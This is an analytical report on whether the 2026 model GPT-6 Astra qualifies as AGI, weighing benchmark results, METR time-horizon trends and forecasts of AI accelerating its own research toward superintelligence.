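Until April 2026, OpenAI stood to gain a great deal of money from an early finding that it had reached AGI, while Microsoft would have benefited from a later one. OpenAI shared its revenue with Microsoft, and those payments would have ended once OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had originally excluded AGI as well.

On 27 April the two companies changed the deal so that the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to the newsletter TechTrenches. When a reporter asked at the Astra briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

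The change removed one reason to distrust OpenAI, because the company no longer saves money by declaring AGI. But it also removed Microsoft's strong reason to demand proof, and no one now needs to check the declaration to protect a contract.

### The AGI Society's comparison

Brockman and Huang had given no test of their own, so the AGI Society, which grew out of the research community that popularised the term "AGI", compared Astra with tests others had proposed. It published the comparison on 10 September and concluded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

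Astra's clearest success was on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games. The society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for two older tests, the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain. Astra could very likely hold a conversation as well as GPT-4.5, which had already fooled most judges in the Turing test, but this is an inference from the earlier model's result.

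Other tests on the society's list require a body, so Astra can't take them on its own. In the Coffee Test, a machine has to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. In the Robot Student Test, it has to attend university and earn a degree. A definition of AGI limited to cognitive tasks would exclude the Coffee Test, but perhaps not all of the Robot Student Test.

The Employment Test, proposed by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, measures how many ordinary human jobs a machine can do acceptably. It is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, so the company's GDPval benchmark of professional tasks would have been relevant. OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch materials, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reported. The claim therefore lacked the company's own best measure of paid work, though the omission doesn't mean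 Astra did badly.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

To measure how well people play these games, which come without instructions, ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public without selecting for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Because this excludes people who gave up, the baseline is somewhat more demanding than a median for everyone who played would be.

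ARC Prize ran Astra with its own standard software and with OpenAI's version. The standard software gives every model the same simple interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The table gives Astra's scores at each level of reasoning the testers allowed.

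| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored almost equally well at every reasoning-effort setting. Even with effort set to none, it beat its best result on the standard software by 34 points. Constantin (2026) concludes from this, in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, that the score came from the harness, the software around the model.

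That goes too far, because OpenAI's software didn't contain solutions to the games. It let Astra keep its train of thought, as the human players had all along. A person who forgot everything after each move except a few written notes would also do worse, and that wouldn't show they were less intelligent. The 99.9% score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people on a short game. The standard score better measures whether a model can decide for itself what to remember, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions too.

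The widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is misleading because Sol's score came from the standard software. Astra scored 62.7% with that software, which is still a very large improvement. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI had reported that changing two settings tripled its scores on the test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5, an earlier model from 2026.

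Astra's way of playing also suggests more than pattern-matching. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did, and the order of its planned moves. In a separate trial that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added rules for combat and a model of moving guards. With its reasoning preserved and effort set to maximum, Astra needed on average about half as many actions per level as the human baseline.

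ARC Prize nevertheless says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing in them happens by chance. Real work often has none of these properties. Ordinary people can solve the games, so failing them would be good evidence that a system is not AGI, but a system could pass and still be unable to run a project whose goal keeps changing. Astra also loses its shorthand when a game ends, so it doesn't get better at games in general by playing them.

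### Mathematics and office work

OpenAI's launch figures show how uneven Astra still was. The last column gives the best score among the Claude models that OpenAI listed.

| Test | What the model does | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Finds items on detailed screens | 92.7% | 76.9% | 87.3% |
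| OSWorld 2.0 | Operates a desktop computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Completes complex professional tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Works at a text command line | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answers expert academic questions | 57.2% | Not given | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Carries out office workflows | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

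Astra can see a screen very well, which removes one of the weaknesses on Todd's list from early 2026. It is worse at using what it sees to finish a job. The OSWorld score includes partial credit, so Astra completed fewer than 72.6% of those tasks in full. Its score on office workflows is more than double its predecessor's, but most of those workflows would go wrong if a company let Astra run them unsupervised.

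Reliability is a related problem. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) ("GPT-6 is much more capable, but the industry still has no consensus on AGI") reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 70 minutes at 80%.

Astra scored lower than Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's own table lists Astra at 61.2, Opus 5 at 63.1 and Fable 5.1 at 65.7. If Astra's general ability makes it AGI, those two models probably qualify as well.

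### The Navier–Stokes proof

Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. A stronger internal model found the proof, though many people connected it with Astra. Astra translated the finished proof into a form that a computer can check, and verified it.

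Another system made the discovery, so it can't count towards Astra's breadth, but it suggests that OpenAI's best unreleased system was further along than Astra. Astra has its own mathematical achievements, such as helping to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240.

### Forrester's "barely competent" AGI

The verdict from Forrester is unusually useful because the research firm wrote down its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra, so nobody could have fitted them to the model. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* defines AGI as software that pursues goals on its own across different domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. Forrester expected AGI to arrive in four stages (competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent),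 with the first between 2026 and 2030.

Astra did best on tool-building, since it wrote new programs during the ARC games, while the first stage only required it to combine existing ones. It barely met the requirement for learning, because it can refine its methods within a session but loses what it learned when the session ends. Forrester calls collaboration "the thin leg". Astra can clarify a goal by asking questions, but it doesn't negotiate trade-offs or adapt to a colleague over months.

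Forrester describes its first stage, "competent AGI", as acting effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is hard to reconcile with its own definition of AGI as autonomous software that works across domains. A good coding agent could qualify for this stage without being general. Forrester's standard is also much lower than Google DeepMind's for "Competent AGI", which has to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. Astra may well have met Forrester's standard without meeting DeepMind's.

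### Marcus and the ten tasks

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) called the model a genuine advance and said its shorthand vindicated his long-standing argument that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. But he expected it to do best where a computer can check the answers and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. When Huang declared three days later that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

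Marcus prefers ten tasks from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They bet at odds of 10 to 1 on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027, and they treat success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. The right-hand column lists the public evidence on each task from around Astra's launch.

| Task | Evidence in September 2026 |
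|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and twists, and summarise it accurately | Not among the launch tests |
| Read a new novel and explain the characters' motives and conflicts | Not among the launch tests |
| Write engaging short biographies with no invented facts | Astra invents less than Sol did, but still invents some things |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Strong: ARC-AGI-3, though its games are small |
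| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Praise from a legal software company, but no published test |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Weak: Astra still fails many shorter coding tasks |
| Write a book of Pulitzer Prize quality with little human help | None offered |
| Write a screenplay of Oscar quality with little human help | None offered |
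| Make a Nobel-quality scientific discovery with little human help | The Navier–Stokes proof is arguably comparable, but another model found it |
| Turn any written mathematical proof into a form a computer can check | Strong but incomplete: Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof |

On launch day Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The news summary *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* reports that a few days later he put Astra's total at one or two, which is still far below eight. The most likely candidates are the video games and the mathematical proofs.

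Requiring eight tasks sets the bar too high for AGI in the ordinary sense, though. A system that did everything on the list except the book, the screenplay and the discovery would score seven and fail, so passing requires at least one achievement that hardly any human manages. A reader made this objection when Marcus and Brundage announced the bet, and Forrester makes it too. The list works better as a test of something between AGI and superintelligence. But Astra's score on the other seven tasks is still a fair worry, because several of them, such as following a film, are things that ordinary people do without effort.

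### What other researchers thought

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, doubts that Astra has matched all human cognitive abilities. He told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but this was a prediction, and such a failure would rule Astra out as AGI only under a definition that requires AI to match people at everything.

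Rebecca Johnson does not believe Astra is AGI, because AGI has no stable definition to judge it by. She is right about the definition, but this only justifies withholding judgment, since without a stable definition nobody can establish that Astra falls short of AGI either.

Two founders of the AGI field told Musser they had other complaints. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human brain, have read less than a person and still reason better. Most definitions of AGI don't require such efficiency. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and says it lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. Being limited to what Goertzel can do would count strongly against a claim of superintelligence, but it comes close to supporting a claim of human-level intelligence, since he is an expert in several fields.

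虎嗅网 goes further, concluding that the dispute itself shows AGI hasn't arrived, because nobody would argue about real AGI. But much of the dispute is about what "AGI" means, so it is poor evidence about GPT-6 Astra itself.

By October some of the doubts had shifted to the scores themselves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers and benchmark makers suspected Astra's record scores came from heavily optimised prompts. Constantin noted that OpenAI had also revised five of its published figures after the launch. The suspicion is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize ran the tests itself and published both sets of results. All of these verdicts are about the September 2026 model and don't settle the matter for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

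## The case for AGI by about 2030

Whether or not GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI, it more than doubled its predecessor's score on office workflows. The main argument for AGI by about 2030 is that gains like this have followed a fairly regular trend for years, and that the trend doesn't have far left to go. The argument has four premises:

1. The inputs to AI progress, such as computing power and training methods, will keep growing for the next few years.
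2. Ability will keep rising as the inputs grow, as it has so far.
3. The tests that show this rise measure something close to general ability.
4. Human level is close enough on those tests for the trend to reach it by about 2030.

Someone can accept that AI will keep improving and still reject the conclusion, because the tests may mostly measure the skills that are easiest to test.

### Growth in ability and computing power

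Developers keep adding computing power, and better algorithms get more out of the same amount. Developers also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. Newer models reason for longer and run in better agent software.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. To test whether the change was real, Epoch fitted several curves to four measures of ability and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning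 models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that anyone can measure such a speed-up, because no scale of AI ability has equal steps. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but a point on an AI index may represent a small improvement at one end and a large one at the other. This is a good reason to distrust the claim that progress "nearly doubled". It weakens the case for AGI by about 2030 less, because that case depends only on AI reaching human level, however uneven the steps.

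Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better at running them. Epoch expects that pace to slow.

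AI abilities therefore improved faster even as growth in new computing power slowed, probably because training methods got better. That makes the argument less dependent on ever larger chip orders. But part of the gain may have come from moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which previously used little, and companies can't repeat that move once reinforcement learning takes up much of their computing power. AI's own contribution to research, however, helps sustain progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic that put recent progress at about twice its earlier rate.

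### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take humans. METR wanted a more meaningful measure than exam scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) explained that the models of the time could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant and seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps.

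In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first set a length for each of 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, based on how long it takes a person. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took 9 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster took 8 hours. Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, and each task's length was the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, so times of 2 hours and 8 hours average to 4 hours instead of 5. Kwa and colleagues used estimates for the 21 tasks that had no human times.

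AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

- $p$ is the agent's chance of success.
- $t$ is the task's length in human working time.
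- $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is 50%.
- $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's o3, for example, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. If $\beta$ is 0.86 (an illustrative value, with natural logarithms), the curve gives a success rate of 80% on 22-minute tasks and 22% on eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is then a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that it was four to six times shorter.

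The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fit a straight line. From GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3 in 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

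METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a five-hour horizon means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person five hours. People often misread it as the time the model spends working, but when the model succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person.

### From seven months to about four

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the new set, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The old set gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so some of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks.

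The table combines METR's January estimates with later figures for two newer models.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
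| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | Not given |

The Opus 4.6 figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought this was much too low.

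METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it added much longer ones for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate, but METR's headline figures are usually for 50%. The new figure is far above the 12 hours that 虎嗅网 reported for Astra in September, before METR published results on the longer tasks.

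The table roughly matches the faster pace. Going from 2 hours to 40 takes 4.3 doublings, and Astra came out nearly 17 months after o3, so each doubling took just under four months on average. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, compared with 3.3 for doubling every seven months.

### When the line reaches a day and a month

The time needed to reach a longer horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings:

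$$\text{months needed} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

If the best model's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, it has to grow by a factor of 2.6, or about 1.4 doublings, to reach a full working day of eight hours. If the horizon doubles every four months ($D = 4$), this takes five to six months, until around October or November 2026. If it doubles every seven months, this takes nearly ten months, until about March 2027.

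Forecasters are more interested in tasks that take a month, or about 167 working hours. Kwa and colleagues chose this length partly because new employees often start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might learn a job's context as a new employee does. They also cite the researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people on any task those people had a month to do would exceed humans at writing large programs, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. An AI with a one-month horizon only on software tasks would not meet that standard. But it would struggle to reach that horizon without some way to retain what it learned in the first week, an ability GPT-5 lacked on the Hendrycks scorecard.

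In the next table, the best model's assumed horizon in early September 2026 is 40 hours at 50% success and, based on the typical fivefold gap, 8 hours at 80%.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (latest reported) | April 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| 7 months (the trend from 2019 to 2025) | November 2027 | March 2029 |
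| 12 months | September 2028 | January 2031 |

The forecast depends more on the pace of growth than on the starting point. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated that AI would reach a month-long horizon in about mid-2029, or as early as 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued. If all of METR's horizons were ten times too long, these dates would be later by only 3.3 doublings, or one year at the latest pace and nearly two at the old one. If growth slowed to one doubling every two years, month-long tasks at 80% success would be almost nine years away.

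### Tidy tasks and real work

Like GDPval's tasks, METR's are self-contained and have clear instructions. Most involve software, and a program can score the results. In many jobs, by contrast, months may pass before anyone knows whether a decision was right.

Kwa and colleagues looked for this problem by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons varied widely. These results suggest that messy work delays AI without stopping it, but even METR's messier tasks were much tidier than most jobs.

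Time horizons also depend on whose working times are used to measure the tasks. On repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. If that ratio held for longer tasks, one that took a contractor eight hours might take a maintainer 27 to 96 minutes. A long horizon therefore reflects what a skilled newcomer could do in that time more closely than what an established employee could do.

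The November update included work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. These models were stronger than the September version of Astra, so the weakness remained at the end of 2026.

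The most direct challenge is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. Naam's figures imply a horizon of only about 12 minutes on OpenAI's work.

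One reply, which Naam also discusses, is that some of the tasks people give AI at work are impossible. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to complete 80% of all tasks, so the 80% horizon would be short even for a very capable agent. OpenAI's results also look better when the required success rate is lower. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

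Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If AI improved as fast on real work as on METR's tasks, the projected date for completing month-long tasks with 80% success would move from December 2027 to mid-2029 at the latest pace, or from March 2029 to early 2032 at the old one. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the difference persists, the gap will keep widening and the dates based on METR's tasks will be much too early.

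### Few long tasks

The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. METR's January set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from a short day to more than a week and a half of work.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would shift the forecast by only 1.2 doublings, or four to eight months. However, the analysis could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

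Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so a small improvement can take a model across that whole range. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which may have exaggerated the speed-up after 2023. This effect can't explain the growth from o3 to Astra, because those models were already past 30 minutes.

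### Half the time is not reliably

A 50% success rate is too low for most employers, but higher reliability tends to follow. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that AI reaches 80% success on a task two doublings after it reaches 50%. Two doublings took 14 months at the old pace and would take about seven at the latest pace.

But many jobs need more than 80% reliability. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks and a few faulty ones could skew the result. If its curve held that far, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours would have a 99% horizon of only about 12 minutes. Extending that to a full working day would take 5.4 more doublings, which would happen by spring 2028 at the latest pace and autumn 2029 at the old one. Both dates fall before 2030, but they depend on a part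 of the curve that nobody has tested properly.

The failures are also less random than a 50% rate suggests. On tasks of about its horizon length, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could learn which tasks the model does reliably and give it only those. That would make AI useful sooner, but an AI that people trust with only some tasks is not yet AGI under most definitions.

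### What company leaders expect

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI", which sets a higher bar than AGI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work by itself for days or weeks with the tools of a remote worker. In the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could also take considerably longer.

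Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, including scientific creativity. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade.

Sam Altman, who dismisses "AGI" as a marketing term, announced in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to build a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company repeated the date in September 2026. This target is narrower than AGI, since an AI could meet it without being able to do most other jobs.

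All three men see new models before the public does, but they also run companies that need investors to expect rapid progress. Some of the dates the industry previously predicted for AGI have already passed.

### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed many leading AI researchers, used to expect AGI to take longer. On the Limitless Podcast he gave it a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

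Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, which would be superintelligence or very close to it. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

AI can go from weak to expert quickly once a training method works, as it did in mathematics. AI research has some of the same advantages, because an experiment often ends in a number that a program can check. Training models to choose which experiments to run is harder, and METR's staff found no use for the tests that models designed in November. Patel's forecast for every field also requires rapid progress in work such as management and design, where a program usually can't check the answer.

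## Whether AI speeds up AI research, and when superintelligence would follow

Forecasts based on trend lines assume that AI research continues at roughly its recent pace. If AI does more and more of that research, the pace could rise, and superintelligence might follow soon after AGI. Rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI is called an intelligence explosion, an idea more than sixty years old.

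### I. J. Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good made the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. His reasoning goes as follows:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
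4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 4 is the doubtful one. Even if a machine can design a better successor, each generation may take longer to design than the last, because designers find the easy improvements first. Good also treated design as pure thought, but AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes chips, electricity and time.

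Good's starting point is more demanding than necessary. AI that excelled only at AI research could start the process. That makes an explosion easier to start, but the resulting AI might be brilliant at AI research and mediocre at other work.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

A simple model shows what step 4 requires. Let the level of AI software be the amount of useful work that AI does on a fixed set of chips, and suppose AI does all the research. Doubling the software level then doubles the research done per month. Let $r$ be the number of times software doubles whenever the total research ever done doubles. The time each doubling of software takes, compared with the one before, is

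$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

The top of the fraction is how much more work the next doubling needs, and the bottom is how much faster the improved AI works. If $r$ is 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much work, but the AI works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 71% as long as the last one. If $r$ is 0.5, the next doubling needs four times as much work and takes twice as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

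| Doubling of software | $r = 2$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 4.2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 3rd | 3 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| 4th | 2.1 months | 6 months | 48 months |
| First ten together | 20 months | 5 years | 511 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. With $r$ at 2, the formula allows infinitely many doublings within 21 months. That is impossible, because there must be a limit to how much work a given chip can do. The model therefore describes only the start of an explosion.

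### Davidson's three stages

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The second stage accounts for the chips that experiments need. Doubling the number of researchers without adding chips less than doubles the effort, because some researchers have to wait for results.

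The strengths of the stages multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that one doubling of software gives 1.5 doublings of labour, one doubling of labour gives half a doubling of effort, and one doubling of effort gives 1.2 doublings of software. The product is 0.9, so the loop fades. If the first figure is 2 instead of 1.5, the product is 1.2 and the loop speeds up. A modest error in estimating one stage can therefore reverse the forecast.

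Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, also distinguishes an explosion from a one-time speedup. He expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if the feedback loop weakens, so a measured doubling in pace would not by itself show that an explosion had begun.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, simulates the loop in more detail. The version in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* works roughly like this:

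1. It measures AI ability by "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it.
2. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve, with a few difficult tasks left until last.
3. Coding by people and AI, together with the available chips, determines how many experiments a company can run.
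4. Research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments, determines how much the company learns from them. AI's taste also improves as effective compute grows.
5. What the company learns makes the software more efficient, though each gain is harder than the last.
6. The company trains a new model using the better software, and the cycle repeats. The group added the training step in August 2026, which made very fast explosions less likely.

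The group forecasts four milestones, the last of which is superintelligence. The first is an Automated Coder, AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also has enough research taste to replace the best human researchers. The third is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can replace the best human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks.

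The model needs a starting point, and the group's favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1:

$$\text{months to Automated Coder} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the present uplift, $U$ is the uplift an Automated Coder would give, and $D$ is the doubling time in months. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated $u$ at 2, $U$ at 20 and $D$ at 5 months. That gives 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and end in May 2028.

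The date depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo thought 1.04 was about the lowest plausible value, and starting from that value moves the date to spring 2030. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 4 in April. The 3.5-month doubling time that the group derived from staff surveys would put the date around January 2027.

### Forecasts from April 2025 to August 2026

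Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing *AI 2027*, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a member of the group. Others in the group had medians as late as the early 2030s. The post suggests reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", so roughly four out of five outcomes would be slower.

The table gives the medians of the group's two main forecasters. The milestones changed over time, so the rows aren't all directly comparable.

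| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in 2028 | Superhuman coder (slightly stricter than Automated Coder) in 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 | Slightly earlier than in April |
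| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December 2025, when it introduced a new forecasting model, and moved them earlier again three months later. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two reasons for the second change. METR's revised tasks and the newest AI models both showed time horizons growing faster than the group had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder, which was a judgment rather than a measurement. He had thought it would need to complete three-year tasks at 80% success, and now thought one-year tasks would be enough.

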